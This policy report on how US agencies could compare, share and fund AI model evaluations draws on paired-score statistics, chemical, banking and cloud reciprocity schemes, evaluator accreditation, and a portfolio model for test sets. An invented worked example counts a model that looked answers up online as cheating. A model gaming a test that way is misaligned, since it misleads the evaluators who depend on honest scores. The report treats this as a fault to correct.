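According to NAAIMES, testers should always mark answers with the same criteria and graders, but how far they should standardise prompts and settings depends on the purpose of the test. If they want to know what a model is capable of, a prompt that suits one model and confuses another will not give a fair comparison.

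Testers who tune a prompt should use different questions for tuning and for the final score. Otherwise they may find a prompt that just happens to suit the scored questions. As a starting point, NAAIMES suggests using 70–80% of the questions for tuning and 20–30% for the final test. With 600 questions, that would leave only 120 to 180 for the final test and make the score much less precise. Agencies would do better to tune on old or retired questions if they have enough similar ones.

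The network's guidance does not cover tests of safeguards and only partly applies to agents, although the biggest disagreements described above came from tests of agents. For those it refers testers to other documents, including the NIST draft.

### Comparing two agencies' tests

Medical laboratories check one another by measuring portions of the same sample. Agencies could do something similar with an AI model, in five steps:

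1. They agree in writing on the question, the model version, the test items and the size of gap that would matter. They do this before either has seen a result.
2. Both run the items with one fixed harness, including the same prompts, safeguards, limits and scoring code. Each does several runs to find out how much its own score varies by chance. A larger gap between the agencies suggests a fault or a difference in how they accessed the model.
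3. Each agency runs the items again with its own best harness, which it has tuned on other questions. Any new gap shows how much the agencies' methods matter.
4. They exchange transcripts, and each scores the other's. If they give the same transcript different marks, the scorer is part of the problem.
5. They write one account of the differences, which lists the cause of each disputed result and says which ones they could not explain.

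Using the fixed harness first is important because if the agencies started with their own harnesses, the prompts, tools and scorers could all differ at once, and it would be hard to tell which had caused a gap in results. But agreement in the second step is not independent confirmation, because the agencies share a harness.

Confidentiality terms can restrict the exchange of transcripts. METR tested Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the account METR published, although METR says the review did not change its conclusions. For a classified test, the agencies could run the whole comparison on unclassified questions, which would check the testers' equipment and methods but not the classified questions.

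### A worked example

Suppose Agencies A and B each use their own harness to ask a model the same 600 questions. The model scores 50% on Agency A's harness and 56% on Agency B's. The number of questions and the scores are similar to those of DualChem, the chemistry test.

| | B right | B wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A right | 270 | 30 | 300 |
| A wrong | 66 | 234 | 300 |
| Total | 336 | 264 | 600 |

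The agencies' results match on 504 of the 600 questions, so the gap comes entirely from the other 96. Each question is worth 1 if the model was right only in B's test, −1 if it was right only in A's, and 0 if the results match. The average is (66 − 30)/600, or 0.06, which is the 6-point gap.

The standard error measures how much that gap would typically vary with a different set of similar questions. The variance of the values is the average of their squares minus the square of their average:

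96/600 − 0.06² = 0.1564

Dividing by 600 and taking the square root gives a standard error of 0.016, or about 1.6 percentage points. The 95% interval for the gap is therefore 6 ± 3.2 points, or roughly 3 to 9.

If the agencies treated the two runs as unrelated, they would add the variances of the two scores instead:

√((0.50 × 0.50 + 0.56 × 0.44)/600) = 0.029

This gives a standard error of about 2.9 points and an interval from about 0.4 to 11.6. The calculation would be right if each agency had drawn its own 600 questions, because one agency could then have drawn an easier set by luck. Here both used the same set. If it happened to contain many hard questions, both scores would fall and the gap between them would hardly change. Adding the variances counts this luck twice, although most of it cancels out when one score is subtracted from the other. If the results were unrelated, the agencies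 would disagree on about 300 questions, not 96.

The choice of method can change the conclusion. With a gap of 4 points and the same 96 disagreements, the paired interval would be about 0.8 to 7.2 points, so chance would be an unlikely explanation. Treating the two sets of results as unrelated would give an interval of about −1.6 to 9.6 points, and the agencies might wrongly dismiss the gap as chance.

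Both calculations assume that the questions are independent. If many of them are about the same few chemicals, the true uncertainty is larger. With single runs, the agencies also can't tell how many of the 96 disagreements would disappear if they ran the test again, so it would be better to use each agency's average over several runs for each question.

If a third agency joined, comparing every pair of agencies would become clumsy. In NIST AI 800-3, CAISI published a statistical approach that estimates each question's difficulty along with the models' performance. CAISI tried it on 22 models and three public benchmarks and found that it often measured uncertainty more precisely than current methods. Testers could extend it to estimate an effect for each agency.

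The calculation shows that the gap is probably real but not what caused it. For that, the agencies have to read the transcripts. Suppose they find these causes:

| Cause | Right only for B | Right only for A |
|---|---|---|
| A's token limit stopped the model too soon | 25 | 0 |
| A's scorer rejected a correct answer | 18 | 0 |
| B's model found the answer online | 11 | 0 |
| B's prompt led the model to refuse | 0 | 16 |
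| No clear cause | 12 | 14 |

Two of these causes call for a correction. Agency A's total should rise by the 18 answers its scorer wrongly rejected, to 318 (53%). If cheating counts as failure, Agency B's total should fall by 11, to 325 (54.2%). The gap then shrinks to 1.2 points with a standard error of about 1.4, so it could easily be due to chance. These corrections assume that the agencies also checked the 504 questions on which they agreed and found no similar mistakes.

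The token limit and the refusals are different because they reflect what each harness could get out of the model. At least one of the two harnesses produced an honest correct answer to 355 questions, or 59.2%. A security official might reasonably care about that figure, since a determined attacker could try both methods. But it gives the model two chances at each question, so it isn't comparable with either agency's score.

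### When scores should differ

Agencies answering different questions, such as a security agency and a benefits office, should not try to agree on one number. Astra's two headline scores average 81.3%, which does not describe how it performed with either harness. ARC Prize plans to publish results from both harnesses with clear labels, and government testers could do the same.

UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* reports that the institutes agree testers should first state their purpose, then choose whether to measure a model's best performance or its performance in expected use. The institutes have not agreed on how flexible a common report template should be.

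NIST is working on both common and customised tests. MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* describes a programme with common metrics, which suit a buyer comparing several models. According to ANSI (2026), the American standards body, a separate NIST draft sets out a four-stage method for organisations to build tests around their own needs. An office that has already chosen a product may learn more from a customised test.

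An agency can also excuse a bad test by saying that it has a different purpose. To guard against this, agencies with different purposes could all run a small set of common questions with one fixed harness. With 100 questions and the same rate of disagreement as in the example, the standard error would be about 4 points, so the check would reveal a badly broken test but could easily miss a gap of 5 points.

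## Accepting another agency's test instead of repeating it

Once agencies can compare their tests, some may be able to accept another agency's result instead of running their own test, an arrangement called reciprocity. In the invented inventory, Agency B could have accepted Agency A's results on the intrusion tasks and saved most of its $400,000, spending the rest on rerunning a small sample.

### Data, findings and decisions

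An agency can accept another's raw data, such as the transcripts and the score for each task, and draw its own conclusions. It can accept a technical finding, for example that Model X solved 40% of the intrusion tasks with its filters off. Or it can accept a decision about acceptable risk, for example that the model is safe enough for officials to use on confidential files.

An agency can reuse another agency's data and findings more easily than its decisions. A transcript shows the same attack whoever reads it, and an agency that doubts the score can rescore it. A finding requires more trust, because it depends on the scoring rule and on how hard the testers tried, but another agency can check both. A decision also depends on what the agency will use the model for, who gets hurt if it fails, and what the law requires. A tourism office and a tax office could both accept a finding that a model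 leaks private information in 1% of conversations, but the tourism office might reasonably use the model anyway, while the tax office might break the law if it did.

An agency that takes only another agency's test data still has to pay people to read it. Taking the finding as well saves that work, but it also means accepting any mistakes the other agency made in scoring the results.

Governments have tried reciprocity for chemicals, bank loans and cloud computing. In each case, they shared data or findings but left at least some of the decisions to the agency or country that would bear the consequences.

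### Chemical tests that 45 countries accept

A company that wants to sell a new pesticide has to give regulators test results showing how the chemical affects people, animals and the environment. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, runs a system called Mutual Acceptance of Data (MAD) that saves the company from repeating the tests for each country. All 38 members and seven other countries accept the results, according to the OECD's *Chemical safety and biosafety*.

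The system works because the countries agreed on methods first. OECD Test Guidelines set out how to do each test, and the principles of Good Laboratory Practice cover matters such as equipment, staff and records. Governments inspect laboratories to check that they follow these principles, and they audit some finished studies. According to the OECD, if a study meets both sets of rules, the other countries are bound to accept the data.

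They don't have to agree on what to do about the chemical. The European Union withdrew its approval of the weedkiller atrazine in 2004, for example, while American farmers still use it.

The OECD's *Saving Costs in Chemicals Management* estimates that its whole programme on chemical safety saves governments and companies a net €309.5 million a year. About two-thirds of that, €206.9 million, comes from pesticide tests that companies don't have to repeat. Companies launch about 11 new pesticides a year and spend €21.5 million testing each one, or €236.5 million in total. They sell them in 3.5 of the world's regions on average, so there are 2.5 regions besides the one where they did the tests. The OECD assumed that without MAD each of those regions would refuse 35% of the data:

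€236.5 million × 2.5 × 0.35 = €206.9 million

The 35% is the weakest part of the estimate. It comes from a 2018 survey that asked companies, which benefit from the system, what would happen without it. If regulators would refuse only 10% of the data, the saving on pesticides would be about €59 million. The OECD considers its figure conservative, because it thinks countries would be unlikely to accept so much data from unfamiliar methods. The programme costs €8.4 million a year, so it would pay for itself even if the OECD had overestimated the savings thirtyfold.

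Regulators also write their pesticide reviews in a common format so that others can use them, which saves another €2.2 million, about 1% of the saving from the test data. A review costs far less than the tests, so the smaller saving doesn't prove that regulators distrust one another's conclusions. But it suggests that AI agencies could get most of the financial benefit of reciprocity by accepting data from expensive tests, even if they disagree about what the data mean.

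American AI testing doesn't yet have the foundations that MAD relies on. CAISI's guidance on methods is voluntary, no inspectors visit the testers, and no general rule obliges one agency to accept another's data. Developers also keep changing their models after a test, whereas a chemical stays the same.

### One review for a large shared loan

American bank regulators share findings as well as data. Banks often split a very large loan so that no single bank bears the whole loss if the borrower fails. If the banks have different regulators, several teams of examiners could study the same borrower and reach different conclusions.

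The regulators set up the Shared National Credit (SNC) programme in 1977 to avoid this. It covers loans of $100 million or more shared by at least three unrelated supervised institutions, according to the *2025 Shared National Credit Report* from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC). The OCC runs the programme with the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). In 2025 it covered 6,857 borrowers and $6.9 trillion in commitments, according to the Federal Reserve's *Agencies issue 2025 Shared National Credit Program report* (2026). The agencies held reviews in the first and third quarters, as the FDIC's *2025 SNC Program Charts* (2026) shows, and concentrated on heavily indebted and struggling borrowers.

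Examiners from the agencies review a loan together and give it one rating on a common scale. That rating applies at each supervised bank that holds part of the loan. The agencies still judge each bank separately, because a loss that a large bank could absorb might ruin a small one.

A bank can appeal a rating it disagrees with, and some banks appeal because they think the rating is too generous. The OCC's *Appeal of Shared National Credit (First Quarter 2023)* describes a bank that wanted a "pass" rating lowered because the borrower had high debts and was reorganising its business. In a separate case the OCC published under the same title, three senior examiners from the agencies upheld a pass rating. They acknowledged that the borrower's revenue and earnings were falling but found that the lead bank's projections reliably accounted for this.

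The programme has lasted almost 50 years, so the regulators presumably find it worthwhile, though the annual results cover the quality of the loans and not how much work the joint reviews save. The three regulators also do much the same job, which makes it easier for them to agree on a rating than it would be for agencies testing AI. The NSA and a benefits office, for example, would struggle to agree on one rating for a model.

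The NSA, CISA and the Commerce centre have more in common, so they could test a model's hacking ability together and issue one finding, with an appeals panel drawn from all three. An agency that helped run a test also has less reason to distrust the result than one that only receives another agency's report.

### A cloud security review meant for every agency

Cloud security is the closest precedent for AI, because many federal agencies buy the same services from the same companies. The White House budget office (OMB) set up the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) in 2011, and the General Services Administration (GSA) runs it. FedRAMP's *Agency Authorization Playbook* uses the phrase "do once, use many" for the idea of reusing another agency's security assessment.

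An independent assessor first tests a cloud provider's security controls, such as encryption and limits on who can log in. An official at one agency reads the assessor's report and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Other agencies can then read the same documents and make their own decisions without paying for another assessment.

OMB told agencies to use the programme for almost all their cloud services by June 2014. GAO's *Cloud Computing Security* (2019) found that the number of authorizations under the programme at 24 large agencies rose from 390 to 926 in about two years. But 15 of the 24 also used cloud services that had not gone through the programme. One agency used 90 of these services, and the other 14 used a total of 157. OMB did not effectively monitor whether agencies used the programme as required.

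These figures show that ordering agencies to use a shared process isn't enough if nobody checks that they do. They count services that bypassed the programme, not how many reviews agencies repeated.

GAO also examined the paperwork behind ten systems at four agencies and found gaps that would make a review hard to reuse. At three of the four, reports on the security tests did not fully summarise the results, and a second agency would find it hard to accept a test without them. None of the four had complete plans for fixing the weaknesses that assessors had found. Three had not fully met the requirement to prepare authorizations and send them to the programme office. Officials blamed some of this on unclear guidance. The findings cover only four agencies, so they can't represent the whole government.

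Four years later, GAO's *Cloud Security* (2024) found that authorizations had risen by about another 60%, but nine agencies still used services from outside the programme, and OMB still wasn't monitoring them properly. Estimates of the cost of an authorization ranged from tens of thousands of dollars to millions, partly because agencies and companies calculated costs differently. Without consistent figures, OMB could not tell whether it was meeting its goal of reducing costs.

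Cloud companies also told GAO that they had trouble finding an agency to sponsor them. The sponsor does the work of the first authorization and later agencies benefit from it, so each agency has a reason to wait for another to go first. Some agencies said they lacked the money or staff to sponsor anyone. AI testing could have the same problem if the first agency to test a model pays the whole cost.

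In December 2022 Congress wrote FedRAMP into law and required agencies to presume that the security assessment in a FedRAMP package is adequate for their own authorizations (44 U.S.C. § 3613). Each agency remains responsible for its own security, and its head can still demand more by showing a need for it. The law therefore shifts the burden of proof to the agency that doesn't want to rely on an existing review. GAO's 2024 figures run only to April 2023, four months after the law passed, which is too early to show whether it worked.

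In March 2025 GSA announced FedRAMP 20x, which aims to replace much of the paperwork with automated checks and lets companies apply without an agency sponsor. FedRAMP's *Agency Use* (2026), part of a set of rules that the programme previewed in May 2026, requires agencies to notify FedRAMP when they ask a certified provider for more than the programme does. Agencies should also share their reasons for accepting risks. If several agencies report asking for the same extra document, FedRAMP can add it to the standard package.

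### What exists for AI so far

The American arrangements for sharing AI test results mostly provide common methods. No federal agency has to presume that another's AI test is adequate.

One agreement already in operation concerns USAi, GSA's platform where agencies try out commercial models. On 18 March 2026 CAISI agreed to help GSA and its partner agencies develop ways to test performance and security in officials' everyday work, according to NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026). The two bodies promised guidelines for tests before deployment and tools for measuring performance afterwards. Washington Technology's *GSA, NIST partner to craft evaluation standards for AI tools* adds that they will work on common benchmarks and checklists and hope to reduce duplicated effort.

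NIST's announcement does not mention requiring agencies to accept one another's results, and it cites the administration's instruction to help agencies "conduct their own evaluations of AI systems". Common methods could still lead to reciprocity, since chemical regulators also needed them before they could rely on one another's data. GSA could go further by publishing a test record for each model on USAi. Agencies would then need to test only what is specific to their own work.

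Private evaluators could also produce results for several governments. In February 2025 the AI Safety Institute, as the Commerce centre was then called, chose Scale AI as the first outside company to assess models on its behalf. FedScoop's *US AI Safety Institute taps Scale AI for model evaluation* reports that developers could test a model once and, if they chose, share the results with AI safety institutes around the world. Scale and the institute would jointly set criteria for subjects such as mathematics, reasoning and coding. The partnership has since produced the DualChem test, but there is no public example of a developer using one Scale result to satisfy several institutes.

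Letting developers choose whether to share results is a weakness, because they could pass on good results and keep bad ones private. Institutes could require developers to register each test before it starts and then share the result whatever it is. Scale's independence is another concern. Its main business is supplying training data to AI developers, and in June 2025 Meta bought 49% of the company and hired its chief executive. An agency might reasonably hesitate to rely on Scale's tests of models from Meta or its rivals.

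### Accrediting the evaluators

Most outside evaluators face some version of this conflict, because they sign contracts with the companies whose products they assess. In *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, Scholl compares them with the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crash. Banks paid these agencies to rate packages of loans, and a bank that didn't like a rating could go to a more lenient agency. The government had certified the agencies, but they still gave top ratings to risky packages.

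Scholl is criticising a plan in which AI developers would choose among government-licensed verifiers and get some protection from lawsuits in return. His argument is strong against any scheme that lets developers choose. It is weaker against one that takes the choice away from them, as the Federation of American Scientists proposed in September 2026. The federation wants Congress to create a non-profit clearinghouse for AI evaluations under CAISI's oversight. An evaluation would go through the following stages:

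1. CAISI approves standards for methods and evaluators.
2. The clearinghouse accredits evaluators at different levels, according to their skills and how thorough an evaluation they can do.
3. A developer that wants an evaluation pays a fee into a common fund, with larger companies paying more.
4. The clearinghouse picks a qualified evaluator by lottery or rotation and excludes any with a conflict of interest.
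5. The evaluator does the work and receives a fee from the fund. The amount depends on the work and not on what the developer paid.
6. The clearinghouse puts a version of the result, without sensitive details, in a store that the public and other agencies can use.

The lottery would remove much of the incentive to please a developer, since a lenient evaluator would be no more likely to get the next job. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* also stresses that small evaluators are vulnerable when they depend on AI companies for money.

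The clearinghouse is only a proposal, and there is little experience with its main feature. After the 2008 crash, Congress asked the Securities and Exchange Commission to study a board that would assign rating agencies to certain products, but the commission declined to create one. Participation in the clearinghouse would also be voluntary, so a developer that disliked the lottery could opt out. To address this, the federation would require an evaluation before a developer could sell AI to the government. It also concedes that CAISI lacks the independence of a financial regulator, and would eventually like to move oversight to a new agency.

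California has gone further than Congress. Its governor signed two laws in September 2026, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). One concerns standards for independent verification organisations, which would employ evaluators, and the other creates a register of evaluators. The state also asked a group of experts to advise by November on what counts as an adequate audit. Third Way's *Check Before Launch* describes two draft federal bills that include similar organisations.

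Accreditation would tell an agency that an evaluator is competent. The agency would still have to check whether a particular test answered its question.

### How to decide whether to accept a result

An agency could work through these steps before it plans a test of its own:

1. Check that it is the same model. The version, the release date, the company hosting it and the safeguards should all match what the agency wants to know about.
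2. Check that the test is relevant to the agency's use. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, warns in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that results may reveal little outside the setting of the test. A score on hospital letters in English may not predict how well a model handles tax forms in Spanish.
3. Check the elicitation. If the worry is an attacker, the testers should have used good prompts, suitable tools and several attempts. If the agency wants to know how a product performs for ordinary staff, a more basic set-up may be better.
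4. Check the date. New prompts and tools can bring out more ability even if the model hasn't changed. An agency might accept hacking results for three months and results on reading documents for a year.
5. Inspect the evidence, including a random sample of transcripts. If 10% of them contain a fault, 20 transcripts have an 88% chance of including at least one (1 − 0.9²⁰). With only five transcripts, the chance is 41%. For a classified test, someone with clearance can do the reading.
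6. Accept the finding, or write down why a repeat is necessary. The note should name the step that the result failed and explain how the new test will differ.

An agency's written reason for repeating a test is the equivalent of FedRAMP's rule on extra requests. It should go to the original testers and into the shared store of results, so that the testers can fix problems that agencies often raise. Preferring its own test should not count as a reason, but wanting an independent check of an ability that could kill many people should, provided that the second test uses a different method.

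For routine uses, Congress or OMB could add a presumption that another agency's test is adequate, like the one for cloud services. This would suit a finding about how accurately a model summarises documents, but it would be a mistake for tests of whether a model can help with biological weapons, because a second test there could be worth far more than it costs.

Agencies also need a way to accept an uncertain result without treating it as a yes or no. The Federation of American Scientists, which proposes that federally funded research centres run the classified cyber tests, suggests that assessors report a model as exceeding the threshold, not exceeding it, or "undetermined". The last category is useful because a test that ran out of time might otherwise look like a pass.

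### When the developer updates the model

Suppose Agency A tests the March release of Model X and other agencies accept its findings. In June the developer releases an update with further training on programming and a new filter for blocking dangerous requests. It still uses the same cloud service. Strictly, the June release fails the check that the model is the same, but repeating every test would waste work. The table below, also invented, shows what the agencies could do with each finding.

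| Finding for the March release | What changed in June | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Solves 40% of intrusion tasks with filters off | More training in programming, which could help with hacking | Repeat the whole test |
| Filter blocks 95% of dangerous requests | New filter | Repeat the whole test |
| Answers 55% of chemistry questions correctly | No new training in chemistry | Test a sample |
| Summarises 92% of benefit claims correctly | No training aimed at summaries, but the style may differ | Test a sample |
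| Cloud service encrypts stored conversations | Nothing | Carry the finding over |

The samples are necessary because training in one subject can change a model's behaviour in others. Even the developer may not know about all the effects.

A finding that a model has a dangerous ability is safer to apply to a later release than a finding that it lacks one. If the March release could build a working attack, officials should assume that the June release can too, until a test shows otherwise. If the March release failed to build one, the June release may have gained the ability through extra training.

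How many questions a sample needs depends on the size of the change that would matter. Suppose both releases answer the same questions and get different marks on a share d of them. To have about an 80% chance of detecting a change of g in the score, at the usual 95% standard, the testers need roughly this many questions:

n = d × (2.8/g)²

If the releases differ on 16% of the questions, detecting a change of 10 percentage points takes about 125 questions. Detecting a change of 5 points takes about 500, which is most of a 600-question test. Sampling therefore saves a lot of work only when a small change wouldn't affect anyone's decision.

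All this depends on agencies knowing that a model has been updated. Their agreements with developers could require a few days' notice and a list of changes. Agencies could also ask the model the same few dozen questions every week to look for unannounced changes, though this would miss small ones. Cloud services have a similar problem, since their security can change after approval. GAO found in 2019 that FedRAMP, the federal programme for approving them, had only a limited process for monitoring their security afterwards.

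### Fitting four tests into 30 days

Reciprocity also saves time, which matters when a developer gives the government access to an unreleased model for at most 30 days. If four agencies each need ten days and take turns, the first three will use all 30 and the fourth will have no time to test.

Suppose each ten-day test consists of three days to set up access, four days on tasks that all four agencies want, and three days on the agency's own tasks. In a joint test, the agencies set up access and run the common tasks once, and then take turns with their own tasks:

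3 + 4 + (4 × 3) = 19 days

That leaves 11 days to investigate surprising results. The agencies could use four of those days to repeat the common tasks with a different harness, which would help catch a mistake that could otherwise mislead all four agencies.

If the developer can support four teams at once, the agencies could run four separate tests at the same time instead of taking turns, and would also finish in ten days. But the separate tests would take 40 team-days of work, compared with 19 for the joint test, and the developer would have to set up secure access four times. The Federation of American Scientists doubts that CAISI has enough staff to evaluate models as fast as the 30-day limit requires, so the joint test's saving in work may matter as much as its saving in time.

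Agencies could easily lose the 11 spare days to arguments about who may see the transcripts or which findings each agency will accept. They should settle those questions before the model arrives, and practise on a public model to check whether the set-up takes three days.

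## Planning and paying for the tests as one portfolio

To run a joint test within 30 days, agencies need tools, test sets and trained staff that someone funded long before the model arrived. They also have to decide which tests to build next and which to drop. One way to do this is portfolio management, which means planning, funding, reviewing and retiring a set of shared assets together, with a named owner for each.

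The US government has applied the method to geospatial data, such as maps of roads, rivers and property boundaries. Federal policy has discouraged duplicate mapping since 1953, but GAO was still finding duplicate data in 2015, three years before Congress turned much of that policy into law. A programme to measure the height of the land has done much better.

### From a circular to a portfolio

The policy, Circular A-16, comes from OMB, the White House budget office. A 1990 revision created the Federal Geographic Data Committee (FGDC), which the Interior Secretary chairs. A 2002 revision divided the data into 34 themes, such as transportation and surface water, each with at least one lead agency.

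Vivek Kundra, then the federal chief information officer, added the idea of a portfolio in *Issuance of OMB Circular A-16 Supplemental Guidance* (Kundra, 2010). He gave each important dataset a manager, who reports to the lead for its theme. The committee recommends priorities across all the themes. A dataset joins the portfolio if several agencies use it, if it serves a goal they share or the president has set, or if a law requires it. Agencies manage all other datasets themselves. Kundra expected the number of themes to stay fairly stable while the datasets within them changed.

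The manager follows each dataset through seven stages. For a map of roads, the manager would:

1. Define what users need, such as street names for ambulance drivers.
2. List the maps that already exist and the gaps in them.
3. Obtain the missing data by surveying, buying or borrowing.
4. Publish the map with a description, so that other agencies can find it.
5. Maintain it as towns build new roads.
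6. Check with users whether it still meets their needs.
7. Archive it when it is no longer useful.

Kundra also fitted the reviews into the yearly budget cycle. Managers report in February on how complete their data are and what they spent. The committee agrees on priorities in March and sends them to OMB and the agencies' finance chiefs in April. Agencies write their budget requests over the summer, OMB reviews them in the autumn, and the president publishes the budget the following February. The new fiscal year starts that October, so the money arrives at least 20 months after the managers' reports.

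The committee could only advise on spending. Agencies and OMB kept control of the budgets, so the lead agency for roads could not stop another department from buying its own road map.

### Why agencies kept buying the same data

GAO's *Geospatial Information* (2012) describes three separate federal road datasets. The Census Bureau built one for counting people, the US Geological Survey licensed one from a company for its public maps, and the Defense Department used another commercial dataset for emergencies. The Transportation Department thought duplicate road data at all levels of government had wasted millions of dollars.

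Agencies were supposed to check a shared catalogue before buying data and to list their planned purchases there. By August 2012 the catalogue had about 835,000 records. A page for planned purchases had opened in May, but no federal agency had listed any by September because the committee had not finished its instructions. Organisations had listed about 4,000 planned purchases on an earlier version of the site. None of the three departments that GAO examined had procedures for checking the catalogue.

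OMB also could not tell how much agencies were spending. It asked them for figures in 2006 and 2007, but some gave incomplete answers and others did not reply. Its regular budget forms covered information technology, and some agencies did not count data as technology. GAO looked for 24 important datasets in the forms for 2013 and found only five.

Officials told GAO that they had other priorities. OMB's staff, for instance, had concentrated on data centres and internet connections. GAO had found much the same failures eight years earlier, in *Geospatial Information* (2004). The committee did not approve a plan to carry out Kundra's guidance until 2014, according to the FGDC.

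GAO's *Geospatial Data* (2015) found that only eight of the committee's 32 member agencies had begun to register their data. For addresses alone, three federal agencies and five states had 29 files between them. The Census Bureau's main file cost about $1.4 billion over ten years. The Postal Service is allowed to give its addresses to the Census Bureau, but the bureau believes that confidentiality law stops it from sharing its own. For the government's effort to map broadband coverage, 17 states used $13 million in federal grants to create or improve their own address lists. The committee had no theme for addresses because no agency had offered to lead one.

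Some of the apparent duplication was useful. GAO found little real duplication among 12 sets of aerial photographs. A farm programme takes its pictures when the trees have leaves, while many states want pictures taken when the trees are bare, because leaves can hide streets, streams and houses.

The hidden spending was probably the most basic of these problems. OMB could hardly decide whether duplicate maps deserved more attention than data centres without knowing what the maps cost.

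### What the 2018 law added

The Geospatial Data Act gives each agency it covers 13 duties, including searching for existing data before paying for new data. The U.S. Code also requires agencies to include geospatial data in their budget requests, keep an inventory and disclose their contracts. The Congressional Research Service notes that the cost of these data had long worried Congress.

Another section of the U.S. Code requires the committee to judge whether each agency meets expectations, has made progress or fails on each duty. OMB must consider these grades when it reviews budgets. Each agency's inspector general, who works inside the agency but also reports to Congress, must audit the agency's geospatial data at least every two years.

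The act also limits spending. Five years after the committee sets standards for the data themes, agencies may no longer use federal money for new data that do not comply. They may still maintain older data, and the committee's chair can grant waivers. But the agencies that would face the limit sit on the committee, so they have some reason to delay the standards that start the five-year period.

Audits have found that agencies' compliance with the Geospatial Data Act varies widely. The Commerce Department met 12 of the 13 duties, according to its Office of Inspector General's *Biennial Audit of the Department's Compliance with Geospatial Data Act Requirements* (2024). NASA had not completed six, according to Nextgov's *NASA Still Falls Short of Geospatial Data Act Compliance, Watchdog Says* (2022). FedScoop reports that auditors at the General Services Administration recommended a process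 for checking existing data before buying more, and that the State Department fell short in six areas, including avoiding duplication. MeriTalk adds that the State Department had no dedicated money for complying with the act.

The Interior Department chairs the committee and is responsible for 59 datasets, about 35% of the portfolio. Even so, the department's Office of Inspector General's *The U.S. Department of the Interior Is Making Progress in Its Management* (2024) reports progress on only nine duties, down from ten in 2022. The department's bureaus did not know how much they spent on geospatial data. The auditors also thought that managers might avoid having their datasets added to the portfolio because inclusion brings scrutiny and paperwork. Three of the nine bureaus had no datasets in the portfolio.

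By law, the audits should also cover the spending limit. But according to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General, inspectors general agreed to concentrate on the 13 duties, so these audits can't show whether the limit works. They also don't measure how much duplicate data the government still buys.

### Measuring the height of the whole country

The 3D Elevation Program, which the Geological Survey leads, is a more encouraging example. For most of the country, aircraft map the height of the ground with lidar, which measures how long laser pulses take to bounce back. Engineers use the data to predict floods, and geologists use it to find landslides. Agencies and states used to buy much of this data separately and at different levels of detail.

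The Geological Survey and its partners began by asking users what elevation data they needed. Their study, the National Enhanced Elevation Assessment of 2012, covered 34 federal agencies, all 50 states and a selection of other users. These users listed 602 activities that required better data. For each one, they described how accurate and recent the data had to be and what benefits they expected.

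The study used five quality levels, so that a flood engineer and a forester could state their needs in the same terms. The programme chose the second-highest level for most of the country. That level requires at least two laser measurements per square metre and allows a typical height error of about 10 centimetres. Alaska got less detailed radar measurements, because cloud and distance make aerial laser surveys difficult there.

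GAO reported that the study found a coordinated programme could bring new benefits of more than $1 billion a year. The government chose a more modest plan to cover the country in eight years. It would cost about $146 million a year and bring estimated benefits of $690 million a year, or $4.70 for each dollar spent. The benefit estimates came from the data's users, who had a reason to estimate high because they wanted better data.

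The Geological Survey regularly invites states, counties, tribes and other agencies to propose areas and share the cost. A partner that wants finer detail pays the extra cost, and everyone can use the data for free. By late 2024, suitable data were available or in production for more than 95% of the country. The programme had aimed to finish in 2023, but its annual funding started well below $146 million.

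Elevation was an easier case than roads or addresses because hills seldom change, their height isn't private, and lidar became cheaper. Still, the organisers knew what the data were worth to each user before they asked for money, and a county that paid could see what it got. The method favours places that can pay, so poorer ones may wait longer unless the federal government covers more of their share.

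### The life of an AI test set

AI agencies could begin with a similar survey, in which each agency describes the decision it has to make, how large an error it can tolerate, how soon it needs a result and the consequences of a wrong decision. The agencies could then agree on a few quality levels. A basic test might put 100 questions to the public version of a model. A standard test might use 600 questions, with several attempts at each. A thorough test could add tuned prompts, a version of the model without filters and paid experts to read the transcripts. An agency that needs more than the standard level would pay for the extra work.

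In this portfolio the themes would be risks. The invented example below gives each one an owner and a rule for retiring its test.

| Risk | Owner | Users | Current test set | Budget this year | Next review | Retire the set when |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking into company networks | Agency A | White House security staff | Intrusion Set 1, version 1.3 | $1.2 million for three runs | January | Models from two developers solve 90%, or the tasks leak |
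| Help with chemical weapons | Agency D | Security and health officials | Chemistry Set 2 | $0.8 million for two runs | January | Models from two developers solve 90% of the hardest third, or the questions leak |
| Help with biological weapons | Agency E | Security and health officials | None; first version due in September | $2 million to build one | Monthly until it is ready | Experts decide that the tasks no longer match the danger |
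| Wrong advice to benefit claimants | Benefits department | Benefits offices | None; first version due in June | $0.5 million to build one | March | The rules on benefits change |

The owner takes the set through the same seven stages that a road map goes through. Users first describe the decision they face, and the owner checks the inventory for a test that would help. If there is none, the owner builds or borrows one and puts it in the shared store. The owner then corrects mistakes, reviews the set and finally archives it.

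An AI test set can reach the last stage much sooner than a map. In July 2025, when Epoch AI launched the hardest tier of FrontierMath, the best model scored about 5%. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, according to the technology outlet QbitAI, and Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning it had become too easy to be useful for comparing the best models. The two scores are not strictly comparable, because Epoch corrected the set between the two tests.

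A test is most informative when models solve some tasks and fail others, and that period was probably much shorter than 14 months. It is possible to estimate its length with the curve that CAISI uses to relate a model's ability to its chance of solving a task. Suppose all the tasks are equally difficult and the best model's ability rises steadily. If p is the share it solves, ln(p/(1 − p)) then rises in a straight line. It goes from −2.94 at 5% to 3.71 at 97.6%, or about 0.475 a month. Getting from 20% to 80% requires a rise of 2.77, which takes:

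2.77/0.475 = 5.8 months

An agency that reviewed the test once a year could miss this period completely. A quarterly review would fall within it once or twice.

The owner also has to start on a replacement early. If a new set takes six months to write and the owner retires the old one when the best score reaches 90%, they have to start the new one when the best score reaches about 34%. If the new set took 20 months, as DualChem did, the owner would have to start on the second version before finishing the first.

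The geospatial budget cycle takes 20 months, longer than FrontierMath's hardest tier stayed useful, so an AI portfolio needs some money that managers can move during the year. Scores may rise more slowly in subjects other than math, and a test set that mixes easy and very hard tasks should last longer.

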